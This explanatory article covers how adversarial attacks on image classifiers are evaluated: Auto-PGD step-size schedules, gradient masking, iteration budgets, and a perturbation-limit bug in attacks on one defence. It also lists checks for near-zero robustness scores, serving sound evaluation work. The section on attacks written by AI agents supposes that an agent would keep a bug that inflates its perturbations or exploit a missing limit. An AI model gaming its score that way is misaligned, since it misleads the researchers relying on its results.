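The obvious remedy is to start with long steps and shorten them. Auto-PGD, the version of PGD that Croce and Hein published in 2020, does this automatically, so the researcher sets only the number of iterations. Croce and Hein designed it to correct three weaknesses of ordinary PGD: the step size is fixed, the search doesn't depend on how many iterations remain, and it doesn't adapt to whether the loss is rising.

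Auto-PGD starts with a step size of 2ε. After the first step, it blends each new move with the previous one:

z = P( xₖ + η · sign(g) )

xₖ₊₁ = P( xₖ + 0.75 · (z − xₖ) + 0.25 · (xₖ − xₖ₋₁) )

Here xₖ is the perturbed picture after k steps, g is the gradient of the loss at that point, η (eta) is the current step size and P is the projection. The first line is an ordinary PGD step. In the second, the attack moves three quarters of the way from xₖ to where that step would have ended and adds a quarter of the previous move, a carry-over called momentum.

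Momentum already solves the one-pixel problem. The first step takes the change from 0 to 8. An ordinary step would then go to −8, a move of −16. Auto-PGD adds three quarters of that move (−12) to a quarter of the previous move (+2), so it arrives at −2. The next ordinary step would go to 8, a move of +10. Auto-PGD adds three quarters of that move (+7.5) to a quarter of its previous move (−2.5), so it arrives at 3, where the model fails. The search lands exactly on the peak by luck, but the example shows how momentum takes it off the corners even at the largest step size.

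In harder cases, the search has to shorten its steps. Auto-PGD considers this at fixed checkpoints. The first comes after 22% of the iterations, and each later interval is 3 percentage points shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of 6. In a run of 100 iterations, the checkpoints fall after iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each one, Auto-PGD halves the step size if either of two conditions holds:

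- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. Of the 19 steps between iterations 22 and 41, at least 15 must have raised it for the step size to survive.
- The step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the search has not beaten its highest loss since then.

The second condition detects searches that pass the first condition's 75% test without making progress. For example, the loss could rise slightly on three steps out of every four and then fall on the fourth by the total it had gained, and the search would keep passing the test indefinitely.

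Whenever Auto-PGD halves the step size, it also returns to the point with the highest loss so far. It therefore uses long steps to explore the region and shorter ones to improve on the best point found. If epsilon is 8/255 and Auto-PGD halves the step size at every checkpoint, the step size would fall from 16/255 to about 0.06/255. Because the checkpoints are set as percentages of the total number of iterations, a longer run spends more iterations exploring. Its loss rises more slowly at first but ends higher than in a shorter run.

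Ordinary PGD gains much less from extra iterations. Croce and Hein ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 iterations on four networks trained to resist attack, using seven step sizes between ε/100 and 2ε. The loss soon levelled off at all but the smallest step sizes, which didn't give better results either. Auto-PGD reached a higher loss at every budget from 25 to 1,000 iterations. An attack reported as "PGD with 1,000 steps" may therefore have stopped making progress early on.

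### How much step size changes the score

Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with PGD on 43 published models trained for L∞ robustness. They ran PGD with step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε, each with and without momentum, and gave every attack 100 iterations and five restarts. With cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six PGD versions on 32 of the 43 models. This comparison is demanding for Auto-PGD, because a researcher who runs only one version of PGD can't know in advance which will be best.

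On average, Auto-PGD was only slightly stronger than the most reliable version of PGD, which used momentum and steps of ε/4. Average robust accuracy was 54.00% under Auto-PGD and 54.84% under PGD. The differences on individual models were much larger. The table shows the robust accuracy of six CIFAR-10 models under PGD without momentum and under Auto-PGD, both with cross-entropy loss. The last column gives the score from AutoAttack, which includes Auto-PGD.

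| Training method | PGD, ε/10 | PGD, ε/4 | PGD, 2ε | Auto-PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 44.93% | 44.83% | 46.46% | 44.56% | 44.04% |
| Jacobian regularization | 1.89% | 1.89% | 9.67% | 1.90% | 0.26% |
| Ensemble diversity | 7.27% | 5.96% | 17.23% | 3.53% | 1.02% |
| Restricted hidden space | 17.04% | 13.79% | 4.39% | 4.48% | 0.28% |
| Feature scattering | 67.38% | 66.79% | 57.31% | 62.03% | 36.64% |
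| Adversarial interpolation | 71.69% | 71.42% | 62.52% | 69.36% | 36.45% |

Step size hardly matters for the adversarially trained network in the first row. Very long steps work clearly worse in the next two rows and better in the last three. No fixed step size is best for all six models, and a researcher who picked one in advance would have overstated the robustness of some of them by 10 points or more.

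Croce and Hein suspect that the models on which very long steps did best have gradient masking. Their training seems to have distorted the loss so that following the gradient in small steps doesn't help the attack. With steps of 2ε, PGD becomes what they call an "informed random search": it tries one distant corner after another, with the gradient only roughly guiding the choice of the next one. The results with momentum fit this explanation. Momentum pulls the search away from the corners, and it weakened the attack on the feature scattering model, raising the accuracy under steps of 2ε from 57.31% to 61.15%.

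The AutoAttack column shows that on such models, an attack with a better step size still misses many adversarial examples. On the feature scattering model, even the best step size left the score about 20 points above AutoAttack's. When very long steps give much lower scores than short ones, a researcher should suspect gradient masking and try a different kind of attack.

Changing the loss can matter as much as changing the step size. Besides cross-entropy, Croce and Hein used a loss of their own, the difference of logits ratio (DLR). A classifier's logits are its raw class scores, before it converts them to probabilities. For a correct label y, the loss is:

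DLR = −( score of y − highest other score ) / ( highest score − third-highest score )

The numerator of the DLR loss measures how far the correct class is ahead. The denominator cancels any rescaling of the scores, so a model can't flatten this loss just by producing very large scores, as it can with cross-entropy. Croce and Hein tested a network trained with bilateral adversarial training, whose designers had reported a robust accuracy of 66.9%. PGD gave 69.63% with cross-entropy and steps of ε/10, 61.03% with cross-entropy and steps of 2ε, and 35.15% with DLR and steps of 2ε. The values of ε, the number of iterations and the number of restarts were the same each time. AutoAttack lowered the robust accuracy to 26.93%.

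In 2019, Brendel and colleagues already treated settings as a major source of error. To compare their attack fairly with others, they tuned every competitor on every model, trying up to 96 combinations of settings for a single attack. Even after tuning, the rule for choosing steps sometimes affected the result. They compared ordinary PGD with a version that uses Adam, an optimizer that adjusts the step for each pixel value according to its recent gradients. On an adversarially trained MNIST network, accuracy was 60.1% under ordinary PGD and 53.4% under the Adam version. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, it was 57.1% under both.

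### When PGD goes in circles

The endless bouncing in the one-pixel example also happens in real attacks. Without momentum or randomness, each PGD step depends only on the current perturbation. If PGD returns to an earlier perturbation, it will therefore repeat the same sequence forever, and none of the perturbations in that sequence succeeded the first time. In 2025, Doldo and colleagues used this to reduce the computation PGD needs. Their program stores a hash of each perturbation and stops as soon as one recurs.

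The most common cycle alternates between two points on the boundary of the permitted region. It can arise when the nearest perturbation that fools the model lies just outside the region. The gradient points outwards, the projection moves the search back into the region, and the fixed step carries it from one side of the best point to the other. Doldo and colleagues also found longer cycles, mostly on the small images in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes). They never saw a cycle inside the region, like the one that steps of 5 produce in the toy model. They suspect this is because nearly all of the volume of a high-dimensional cube lies close to its surface.

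In tests on 12 defended networks, with up to 1,000 iterations per picture and a step size of ε/4, stopping PGD at the first repeated perturbation gave exactly the same robust accuracy as running all the iterations. It cut iterations by about 90% or more for eight networks, by 42% and 46% for two, and by less than 2% for the other two. When PGD succeeded on a picture, it usually needed only two or three steps. Almost all the computing time in a standard evaluation therefore goes to pictures that PGD will never break, and on many of these PGD is stuck in a loop.

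Once an attack loops, more iterations with the same step size and starting point are useless, but an attack with a different step size or starting point might still find an adversarial example. Doldo and colleagues tried restarting the attack from a new random point each time it looped, with up to 500 iterations per picture in total. This lowered accuracy by at most 0.34 points on the seven CIFAR networks they tested, so the restarts found few adversarial examples that the original starting point had missed.

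Doldo and colleagues also claim that PGD with a fixed step size is often stronger than Auto-PGD, but there is reason to doubt the comparison behind this. On one CIFAR-10 network, they report a robust accuracy of 62.02% under PGD and 69.35% under Auto-PGD. Croce and Hein had tested the same network at the same epsilon and measured 61.86% under PGD with the same step size, but 61.47% under Auto-PGD. The Auto-PGD results differ by nearly 8 points, even though the PGD results almost match. Since an attack can only overstate robustness, the lower Auto-PGD figure is more accurate, and Doldo and colleagues probably ran a weaker version of Auto-PGD than Croce and Hein did. Their results still support the more modest claim that, on ImageNet, PGD with steps of ε/4 came within 1 point of RobustBench's evaluation, which takes much more computation, for four of the five networks they tested.

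### Automatic choice of settings

Recent improvements to Auto-PGD change the loss but keep the step-size rule. *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (Al-Najjar and Jelasity, April 2026) presents a hybrid that uses cross-entropy for the initial gradient and DLR for the rest of the search. A refined version adds a few preliminary steps that push each image away from one of its less likely wrong classes.

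They compared the hybrid with targeted Auto-PGD, which tries particular wrong answers one at a time and is much slower. On a large CIFAR-10 network, ordinary Auto-PGD reduced accuracy to 70.28% with cross-entropy and 68.23% with DLR. The refined hybrid reached 67.44% in 275 seconds, while the targeted attack took 1,938 seconds to reach 67.29%. Across 12 combinations of network and norm, the refined hybrid came within 0.2 points of the targeted attack in 11 cases and within 0.7 in the other. Reversing the order of the losses gave consistently worse results. All of these networks were among the stronger adversarially trained ones, so the experiment doesn't show whether the hybrid works on networks with gradient masking.

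Another approach is to search for the best settings separately for each model. *HO-FMN* (Mura, Floris and colleagues, 2025) starts from an attack that looks for the smallest perturbation that fools the model, rather than any perturbation within a fixed epsilon. It makes the loss, the rule for updating the perturbation and the schedule for shortening the steps interchangeable. For each combination, it searches for the settings that give the smallest median perturbation. It first runs the attack with a few random settings and fits a statistical model that predicts the median from the settings. It then tries the most promising settings and updates its predictions after each trial.

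Mura and colleagues tested 12 defended models and found smaller adversarial perturbations than existing attacks did. They point out that the best settings can differ between models, so each new model needs its own search. They also warn that many published evaluations use an attack's default settings, which can make a model look more robust than it is.

As long as an attack stays within epsilon, tuning it against the model under test can only bring the score closer to the truth. Uneven tuning can make a comparison unfair, though. If a research team searches hundreds of settings against a rival's model but runs the defaults against its own, the rival's model will get a score closer to its true robustness and will look worse for that reason alone.

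### How many iterations are enough

The number of iterations can change the score far more than it did in Mądry and colleagues' results, where going from 7 steps to 20 lowered accuracy by about 4 points. In *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 42 pretrained image encoders, which are networks that convert a picture into a list of features for other programs to use. They added a simple classifier to each encoder and attacked the result with PGD at an L2 ε of 0.25, using step sizes of ε/4 and ε/10 with five restarts each.

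The ViT-B/16 encoder still correctly classified 60.1% of its initially correct pictures after 10 attack steps, but only 8.4% after 200. DINO ViT-S/16 lost only 2 percentage points between 10 and 200 steps, while 17 of the 42 encoders lost at least 20. The score after 10 steps did not predict how much an encoder would later lose (the rank correlation was −0.006, on a scale from −1 to 1).

To find a better predictor, Huang and colleagues looked at how the attack wears down the model's lead, the gap between the score of the correct class and that of its closest rival. They measure everything in units of L, the largest fall in the lead that the gradient at the original picture predicts for any permitted perturbation. Three quantities then determine the outcome:

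- Slack (λ) is the lead on the original picture, divided by L.
- Shortfall (κ) is the amount by which a one-step attack falls short of the predicted drop, divided by L.
- Drift (ρ) is the further drop that PGD achieves beyond the one-step attack, divided by L.

The lead that remains after the attack, again in units of L, is:

m = λ + κ − 1 − ρ

The model still classifies the picture correctly if m is above zero. Suppose the correct class leads by 3 points and the gradient predicts a drop of 2. One step lowers the lead by 1.2 points, and ten steps of PGD lower it by 2.6. As multiples of the predicted drop, the slack is 1.5, the shortfall 0.4 and the drift 0.7. This makes m 0.2, and the correct class still leads by 0.4 points. If a longer attack raises the drift to 1.0, m falls to −0.1 and the model misclassifies the picture. Slack and shortfall don't change with the length of the attack, so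 only more drift can lower m further.

The median drift after 10 steps had a rank correlation of 0.811 with the later collapse. A large drift means that the search was still making progress by turning away from its initial direction, and longer searches tended to make further progress in the same way. Drift can also help researchers decide which encoders to test with the long attack. If they could run it on only 11 of the 42 encoders, the 11 with the largest drift would all be among the 17 that lost at least 20 points. The 11 with the highest 10-step scores would include only 5 of those 17, about as many as a random choice.

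Two pictures can survive a short attack by the same margin but differ greatly in how likely they are to survive a longer one. In a check on five encoders, Huang and colleagues took pictures that had survived 200 steps and attacked them with 500. None of the 478 pictures with low shortfall and low drift failed, but 79 of the 283 with high shortfall and high drift did. So 200 steps were not enough for every picture, and ViT-B/16's accuracy fell further, to about 6%, after 500.

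These results seem to conflict with Doldo and colleagues' finding that PGD usually succeeds within three steps. Much of the difference probably comes from epsilon. Huang and colleagues chose a small epsilon so that many pictures would survive the short attack, which left many of them close to failure. Doldo and colleagues used the standard limits, at which a vulnerable picture tends to fail quickly. The step sizes may also have contributed. Ten steps of ε/10 cover a total distance of only ε, so the short attack had little room to change direction.

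Huang and colleagues also tested four encoders trained to resist attack, and none lost any accuracy when the attack was lengthened from 10 to 200 steps. This is only weak evidence that short attacks are good enough for robust models. At such a small epsilon, these encoders had a much larger margin than ordinary ones, so hardly any image was close to being misclassified. A larger epsilon that brought more images close to misclassification would be a better test.

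No fixed number of iterations is enough for every model. Carlini and colleagues' guidelines are often cited as recommending at least 1,000, but a fixed step size can waste most of them. It is sounder to add iterations until the score stops falling, then change the step size and starting points to see whether it falls again, because a flat score shows only that the search has stopped improving with its current settings.

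### Step size in training

A poorly chosen step size in training can also produce a robustness score near zero, but in this case the score is accurate. Adversarial training with PGD is slow because every step requires another gradient. A faster method takes one FGSM step of length epsilon, but it can fail suddenly. Within a few epochs (passes through the training data), and often within a single one, accuracy under PGD drops to nearly 0% while accuracy under FGSM rises, sometimes above the accuracy on clean pictures. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting.

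*SORA* attributes the failure to using the same, fairly large step every time. The network trains only on pictures at the end of that step, so it isn't penalized for mistakes on the pictures in between. It can reduce its training loss by bending its decision boundary around the end point, which leaves a pocket of misclassified pictures between the original and the attacked one. An FGSM attack steps over this pocket, as training did, while PGD's shorter steps land inside it. The one-pixel model is a simple example of such a network, with its pocket between 2/255 and 4/255.

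*SORA* calls this pattern epsilon overfitting. The researchers took a network trained at 8/255 that had suffered the collapse and measured its accuracy under FGSM at a range of step lengths, including negative ones, which move against the gradient. Accuracy was high at 6/255 but much lower at 2/255. True robust accuracy can't be higher at a larger epsilon, so the figure at 6/255 must be too high. In the negative direction, accuracy was high at −2/255 and low at −6/255. The network had learned to withstand particular step lengths, so an evaluator who tested it only with the FGSM step used in training would have judged it highly robust.

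A researcher can spot the collapse before it happens. *SORA* compares the direction of the gradient at the start of the training step with its direction at the end. The two directions almost agree while the loss is nearly a straight line, and they diverge as the pocket forms. In one training run, their agreement started to fall around batch 3,775, while the gap between FGSM and PGD accuracy became visible only around batch 3,825. Training already computes both gradients, so comparing them adds almost no computation. The paper's training method uses the same signal to shorten the steps when the loss becomes more curved, and it also draws a different random step length for each pixel value. It avoided the collapse on all the datasets and network designs tested, with the same settings for each.

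When PGD reduces a collapsed network's accuracy to zero, that score is correct and not the result of an overtuned attack. But it reflects the settings of that training run and doesn't show that single-step training can't work. In 2020, Wong, Rice and Kolter found that starting each FGSM step from a random point could prevent the collapse. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on a CIFAR-10 network that the three had trained, it kept 43.21% accuracy. The larger network that Mądry and colleagues had trained with multi-step PGD kept 44.04%.

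## When the code lets the perturbation exceed its limit

The effective epsilon of an attack is the actual size of the change in its adversarial examples. For the L∞ norm, it is the largest difference between any pixel value in an attacked picture and the corresponding value in the original. In a correct program, the effective epsilon never exceeds the stated one. A bug can make it many times larger, and in November 2024 experienced researchers published a near-zero robustness score because of such a bug.

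### The defence and the first attack

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) proposed the defence in *Ensemble everything everywhere*. The network receives four copies of each picture, reduced to widths of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels and enlarged again, each with random noise, a random shift of up to three pixels and small random changes of contrast and colour. The classifier then combines predictions from many of the network's intermediate layers instead of using only the last one. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had noticed that when an attack makes the network classify a dog as a car, the predictions from many of the intermediate layers are still "dog".

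Averaging the layers' scores would let an attacker succeed by pushing a single layer's scores to an extreme. To prevent this, Fort and Lakshminarayanan subtract each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, and then subtract each class's highest score across layers from all of that class's scores. For each class, they use a lower-ranked score, such as the third-highest across layers, so an attacker gains little by greatly raising one layer's score for "car".

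They reported robust accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack at an epsilon of 8/255, without adversarial training. A little adversarial training raised these to about 78% and 51%, which they said were 5 and 9 points above the best earlier results. They also found that attacks on their model produced changes a person could recognize as features of the target class, and they proposed that a model with this property will usually be robust.

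The design also makes gradients hard to use, whether or not the model is robust. Random noise changes the gradient every time the attacker computes it. Because the model uses one layer's score for each class, the gradient flows through that layer alone, and the chosen layer can change from one step to the next. Fort and Lakshminarayanan themselves describe this as a game of cat and mouse for the attacker.

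Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024) argued in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* that the defence owed its scores to such effects. Their report of 22 November described an adapted attack that brought the defence's accuracy close to zero at a stated epsilon of 8/255. Two of the four researchers, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, had already helped to break many published defences, so there was little reason to be surprised by the result.

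### How 8/255 became 160/255

The attack ran PGD in up to 20 rounds, each starting from the previous round's output. Starting there is fine if the perturbation is still measured from the original picture. However, the PGD function measured it from its input, which was the previous round's output, so each round could add another 8/255.

Suppose a pixel value starts at level 100 and the attack keeps pushing it upwards. The first round may raise it to 108. The second round treats 108 as the original value and allows anything up to 116. After 19 rounds the value has reached 252, and in the twentieth it hits the top of the scale at 255. In general, if x₀ is the original picture and xₙ is the picture after n rounds, then for every pixel value:

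|xₙ − x₀| ≤ |x₁ − x₀| + |x₂ − x₁| + … + |xₙ − xₙ₋₁| ≤ n · ε

The search may start from a different picture every round, but the program must always measure epsilon from x₀, so it has to keep track of both pictures.

Fort reran the code and measured the total change after each round. It was 8/255 after one round, about 15.8/255 after two, 23.6/255 after three and 30.5/255 after four. The last three figures are slightly below the maximums of 16/255, 24/255 and 32/255 because no pixel value moved the full distance in the same direction every time. Twenty rounds allow a total change of up to 160/255.

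By the fourth round, the change was already larger than the 25/255 that reliably fooled people in earlier experiments on CIFAR-10. From the sixteenth round, the accumulated limit was more than half the range of pixel values, which is enough to turn every picture into the same uniform grey. One attacked picture that Fort reproduces had changed by 83/255, and the damage is obvious. Any classifier would have scored badly under these conditions, so the near-zero score gave no information about this classifier.

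Fort found the error because he could not reproduce the published results with his own version of the attack, which tracked the size of the perturbation. He then examined the attackers' private code. Jie Zhang, first author of the attack report, agreed with his diagnosis by email on 10 December, 18 days after the report appeared. Two days later Tramèr wrote publicly, "This was an unfortunate mistake, sorry about that."

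The bug was easy to overlook because the PGD function was correct. Anyone who inspected that function, or ran it once and measured the result, would have found the perturbation within the limit. Only comparing the final images with the originals could reveal the problem, so it is best for evaluators to do that in a separate script.

### What remained after the correction

Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the bug in a corrected version of their report and repeated the attack within the proper limit, using 100 test images and ten runs. The table compares their results with the other published scores for the defence without adversarial training.

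| Evaluation | Largest change allowed in practice | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort and Lakshminarayanan, using AutoAttack | 8/255 | about 72% | about 48% |
| Zhang and colleagues, first report | 160/255 | near zero | near zero |
| Zhang and colleagues, corrected report | 8/255 | 10.9% | 13.6% |
| Fort, preliminary figure for a stronger model | 8/255 | none given | above 20% |

The corrected report gives starting scores of 61.8% on CIFAR-10 and 47.9% on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-10 score is lower than the 72% that Fort and Lakshminarayanan claimed, probably because Zhang and colleagues attacked a simpler model. Fort says that model was based on a quick public demonstration.

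Most of the original drop was therefore real. On CIFAR-10, the valid attack removed about 51 percentage points, and the bug can account for little more than the remaining 11. On CIFAR-100, the valid attack removed 34 points, which leaves about 14 attributable to the bug.

A score of 10.9% on CIFAR-10 also shows little robustness, because a program that answers "cat" to every image would score 10% under any attack. The 13.6% on CIFAR-100 is more substantial, because a constant answer would score only 1% there. For comparison, the network that Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017 scores 44% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack.

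Fort's figure of more than 20% does not contradict the corrected report. He tested a larger model, which combined predictions from all 54 layers that the original paper used. He also wrote the attack himself, and a less effective attack would give a higher score. Chance may also explain part of the gap. A score near 14% on 100 images has a standard error of about 3 points, and repeating the attack ten times doesn't reduce this error if the images stay the same.

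The two sides drew different conclusions from similar numbers. Zhang and colleagues still hold that the defence is not robust. Fort grants that it has "some vulnerability" to properly limited attacks but calls its robustness non-trivial and much higher than the first report suggested. He also argues that some of the successful attacks change what people see. Both descriptions fit a score between 10% and 20%. But neither result supports the 48% that Fort and Lakshminarayanan claimed on CIFAR-100, unless the actual score behind Fort's "above 20%" is much higher than he indicates. The corrected result also counts against their idea that recognizable attacks are a sign of robustness, because attacks on this model were recognizable even though it had very little robustness.

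### Attacks that leave the permitted region on purpose

Exceeding epsilon during the search is harmless if the final example lies within it. The corrected report describes one such attack, which it credits to Croce and Hein (2021). The attack searches first with a limit of three times epsilon, then two times, then epsilon itself. At a stated epsilon of 8/255, the limits are 24/255, 16/255 and 8/255, all measured from the original picture.

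In the larger region, the attack can find a direction in which the model fails easily. Each time the limit shrinks, the projection pulls the picture back towards the original and the search continues from there. If the picture no longer fools the model, the attack has to find a new failure inside the smaller region, so the wide search only gives it a better starting point. The last picture is the closest to the original, whereas in the faulty program the limit grew each round and the last picture was the furthest away.

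In a paper presented at a conference in 2025, Pan, Wu and colleagues, in *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation*, go back and forth across the limit repeatedly. Their attack aims at one wrong class at a time and runs for 150 steps in five blocks of 30. With an epsilon of 8/255, a block works as follows:

- The step size starts at 4/255 in the first block and halves in each later one.
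- For the first ten steps of a block, the limit is epsilon plus the step size, so 12/255 in the first block and 10/255 in the second.
- For the rest of the block the limit is 8/255, except on one step when it drops to epsilon minus the step size. This pulls the picture inwards and gives the search a partial restart.

After every step, the program copies the current image, clips the copy to within 8/255 of the unperturbed image and tests whether the clipped copy fools the model. The search itself can move up to 12/255 from the unperturbed image, but only a clipped copy can count as a success.

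Pan and colleagues compared this attack with AutoAttack on 105 robust models from RobustBench. This attack found more adversarial examples than AutoAttack on 95 of the models and needed on average about one sixteenth as many gradient computations. Both attacks stay within the same epsilon, so the lower robustness scores are more accurate.

Their explanation of why the method works is less convincing than the results. They point out that widening the limit greatly increases the volume of the search region. For a CIFAR-10 picture, going from 8/255 to 12/255 multiplies it by 1.5 to the power of 3,072, a number with more than 500 digits. But extra volume doesn't by itself make a region easier to search, and almost all of the wider region lies outside the original limit, where success doesn't count. Their other suggestion is more plausible. A search confined to the permitted region can get stuck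 at a local maximum of the loss, and a short excursion outside offers a way around it.

### Errors of scale

An attack can also have the wrong effective epsilon because the program measures the limit in the wrong units. Most image classifiers do not work on raw pixel values. A program first divides the values by 255 and then often normalizes them, by subtracting the average value μ (mu) and dividing by the standard deviation σ (sigma), a measure of how widely the values spread:

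z = (x − μ) / σ

If the attack adds ε to the normalized value z, the pixel value x changes by σ · ε. For ordinary colour photographs σ is roughly 0.25, so an attack that applies 8/255 after normalization changes the picture by only about 2/255. To get the intended attack, the researcher must either divide ε by σ, separately for each colour channel, or build the normalization into the model so that the attack works on ordinary pixel values. The second is safer because nobody has to remember the conversion.

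The table shows how several mistakes change an intended epsilon of 8/255 when the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.25.

| Mistake | Effective epsilon | Robustness score |
|---|---|---|
| Epsilon of 8 on pixel values from 0 to 1 | no limit at all | far too low |
| Clipping normalized values to the range 0 to 1 | up to about 128/255 | far too low |
| Epsilon of 8/255 on pixel values from −1 to 1 | 4/255 | too high |
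| Epsilon of 8/255 applied after normalization | 2/255 | too high |
| Epsilon of 8/255 on pixel values from 0 to 255 | about 0.03/255 | far too high |

The problem in the second row is the clipping range. On ordinary pictures, a program keeps pixel values legal by clipping them to between 0 and 1, but after normalization the legal range in this example runs from −2 to 2. Clipping normalized values to between 0 and 1 turns everything darker than middle grey into middle grey and dulls everything bright. This badly damages the picture before the attack begins, so a classifier may fail on it even if the stated epsilon is zero.

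Leaving this clipping out altogether is a subtler mistake. In *yet another broken defense*, Carlini explains that under the usual MNIST limit of 0.3, an attacker may brighten a black pixel from 0.0 to 0.3 and darken a white one from 1.0 to 0.7. Without clipping to the legal range, the black pixel could also go to −0.3, which is not a valid pixel value. The perturbation would still be within epsilon, so a check on its size alone would miss the error. MNIST images are mostly pure black background, so the omission roughly doubles the range available to most pixels. It matters much less in a colour photograph, where few values lie at either end of the scale.

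Three of the five mistakes in the table make a model look too robust, so a wrong unit is more likely to raise a robustness score than lower it, unless the error removes the limit or damages the picture. Bugs elsewhere in an evaluation can also raise the score. Carlini's article is about a published defence that looked robust because of an error in one line of the evaluation code. Carlini and Fort, who found the errors in these two cases, had good reason to doubt the results, because Carlini had spent years breaking defences and Fort was defending his own.

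Small mismatches are common and mostly harmless. AutoAttack's documentation, in a copy hosted by Ecosyste.ms, lists scores for CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 but marks some as tested at 0.031, because the original papers used that value. On the 0 to 255 scale, 0.031 is 7.905 levels, so the two limits differ by less than a tenth of a level. But saving an attacked picture as an ordinary 8-bit file rounds a change of 7.905 levels to 8, which exceeds the stated limit of 0.031 and can make an automatic check fail. The check therefore needs a small tolerance, far smaller than the excess that a real bug produces.

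### Attacks written by AI agents

Researchers increasingly let AI agents write the attack code, which raises the question of who checks that the attack stays within the limit. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests such agents on 75 defences, 51 from published research code and 24 simplified versions from a self-study course. The agent receives the defence's code, a perturbation limit and 1,000 pictures, and must return altered versions of the pictures that stay within the limit. The limit is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and 0.3 for MNIST. The benchmark then runs the defence on the returned pictures and counts the attack as successful if accuracy falls to less than half its original value.

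The limit is easy to check in this arrangement because the evaluator has both the original and the altered pictures and doesn't have to trust the agent's code. A few lines of code could reject any picture outside the limit or clip it to fit. The paper states the limit but doesn't describe how the benchmark enforces it. Enforcement matters more here than in a human study because the agent may use any method and repeatedly revises its attack to lower the defence's accuracy. If nothing penalized larger perturbations, a program with the accumulating bug would look like an excellent attack, and the agent would have a reason to keep the bug.

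In the published results, the agents instead struggled to make their attacks strong enough. Fort and Lakshminarayanan's defence, which is part of the benchmark, classified 85.2% of the unattacked pictures correctly. Only one of the agents produced a result against it, and its attack left accuracy at 83.7%. Zhang and colleagues' valid attack on the same type of defence left accuracy at 10.9%. An evaluator who had only the agent's result would have judged the defence extremely robust.

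Most attempts failed well before perturbation size mattered. The agent that did best on the research code, built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got 31 of the 51 defences to run in a usable form and obtained gradients from 22. It managed a one-step attack on 13 and a full PGD attack on 11. One of the benchmark's defences classifies only 8.9% of the pictures correctly before any attack, so a low score for it afterwards would mean little. Carlini, Rando and colleagues caution that they may have run some defences in simplified form or with poor settings, and that a successful attack in the benchmark does not prove that the original defence is broken.

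The July 2025 version of the paper reports better results. Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues found that their agents together broke 87% of the course exercises and 37% of the defences from research code. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% of the research defences. Newer results for the benchmark are hard to find, and the 2025 figures are a poor guide to what agents can do at the end of 2026. *Claudini* (March 2026) described agents that designed attacks on language models by repeatedly changing the attack and keeping whatever improved the score. The resulting attacks were stronger than those from more than 30 existing methods. An agent that works this way will exploit a missing limit on the perturbation as readily as a weakness in the model.

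## How to check a near-zero result

A robust accuracy near zero may mean that the model is fragile. It may also mean that the perturbation was larger than stated, that the images no longer showed their original class, or that the evaluation code damaged the images before the attack began. Six checks help tell these explanations apart. The first is to measure the perturbation, because this takes only a few lines of code and an oversized perturbation makes the other results meaningless.

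### Measure the saved examples

The evaluator should save the finished adversarial examples to disk and check them with a second program that shares no code with the attack. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) recommend this in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*. They adopted the practice after the first version of their attack let the perturbation grow from stage to stage.

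The second program loads the original pictures, their labels, the saved pictures and the defence as its designers published it. It should report:

- the size of each perturbation, measured from the original picture, and how many exceed epsilon
- the smallest and largest pixel values, which must lie in the legal range
- the model's accuracy on the original pictures
- its accuracy on the saved pictures

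If accuracy is already low on the originals, the fault lies in the labels, the preprocessing or the way the program loads the model.

Reclassifying the saved pictures matters most for defences that use randomness. Suppose a classifier has an independent 10% chance of getting each clean picture wrong on every attempt. An attack that tests the picture after each of 20 steps and stops at the first error would count 88% of the pictures as broken even if it never changed a pixel. The second program would classify about 90% of the same pictures correctly. It should classify each one several times, because a single pass is noisy. When Zhang and colleagues ran every evaluation ten times on 100 CIFAR-10 pictures, accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.8 points even without an attack.

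If every perturbation is within epsilon and the published defence still misclassifies the pictures, the failures are real at that epsilon. The measurement can't show whether the epsilon was sensible or whether a person would still recognize the pictures.

### Compare with random noise

Next, the evaluator replaces the attack with random noise of the same size. For an L∞ limit, the fairest comparison is noise that randomly moves each pixel value up or down by exactly ε. Noise drawn uniformly between −ε and +ε is milder, with about 58% of the L2 length of the fixed-size noise.

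Random noise should do far less damage than an attack of the same size. In Goodfellow and colleagues' simple linear model, an attack on n inputs moves the output about √n times as far as random signs typically do, or about 55 times as far for a CIFAR-10 picture. Real networks aren't linear, but a large gap should remain. If noise alone reduces accuracy to the level of guessing, the perturbation is large enough to obscure the picture, and you can learn little more from a near-zero score under attack.

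Another possible explanation is that the network is unusually sensitive to noise. Testing an adversarially trained network with the same noise helps to tell whether this is the case, since such networks tend to resist noise better than ordinary ones.

A good result under random noise doesn't prove that epsilon is small enough. Tramèr and colleagues changed an image of a goldfinch into one of a pineapple, but random noise with the same norm as that change was invisible.

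Carlini and colleagues recommend random noise for a different purpose, to check whether an attack is too weak. They suggest trying a few hundred thousand random perturbations on each of about a hundred pictures. If any succeed where the attack failed, the attack needs improvement. Finding none proves little. In their example, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails one time in a billion.

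### Run the attack on reference models

The evaluator should then run the same code, with the same stated epsilon, on two models whose robustness is already well established, one undefended and one adversarially trained. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) gives suitable reference results for 100 steps of PGD at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Accuracy under attack was 0% for an ordinary network and 48% for an adversarially trained one. These results come from only 100 images, so the 48% could easily be off by several points.

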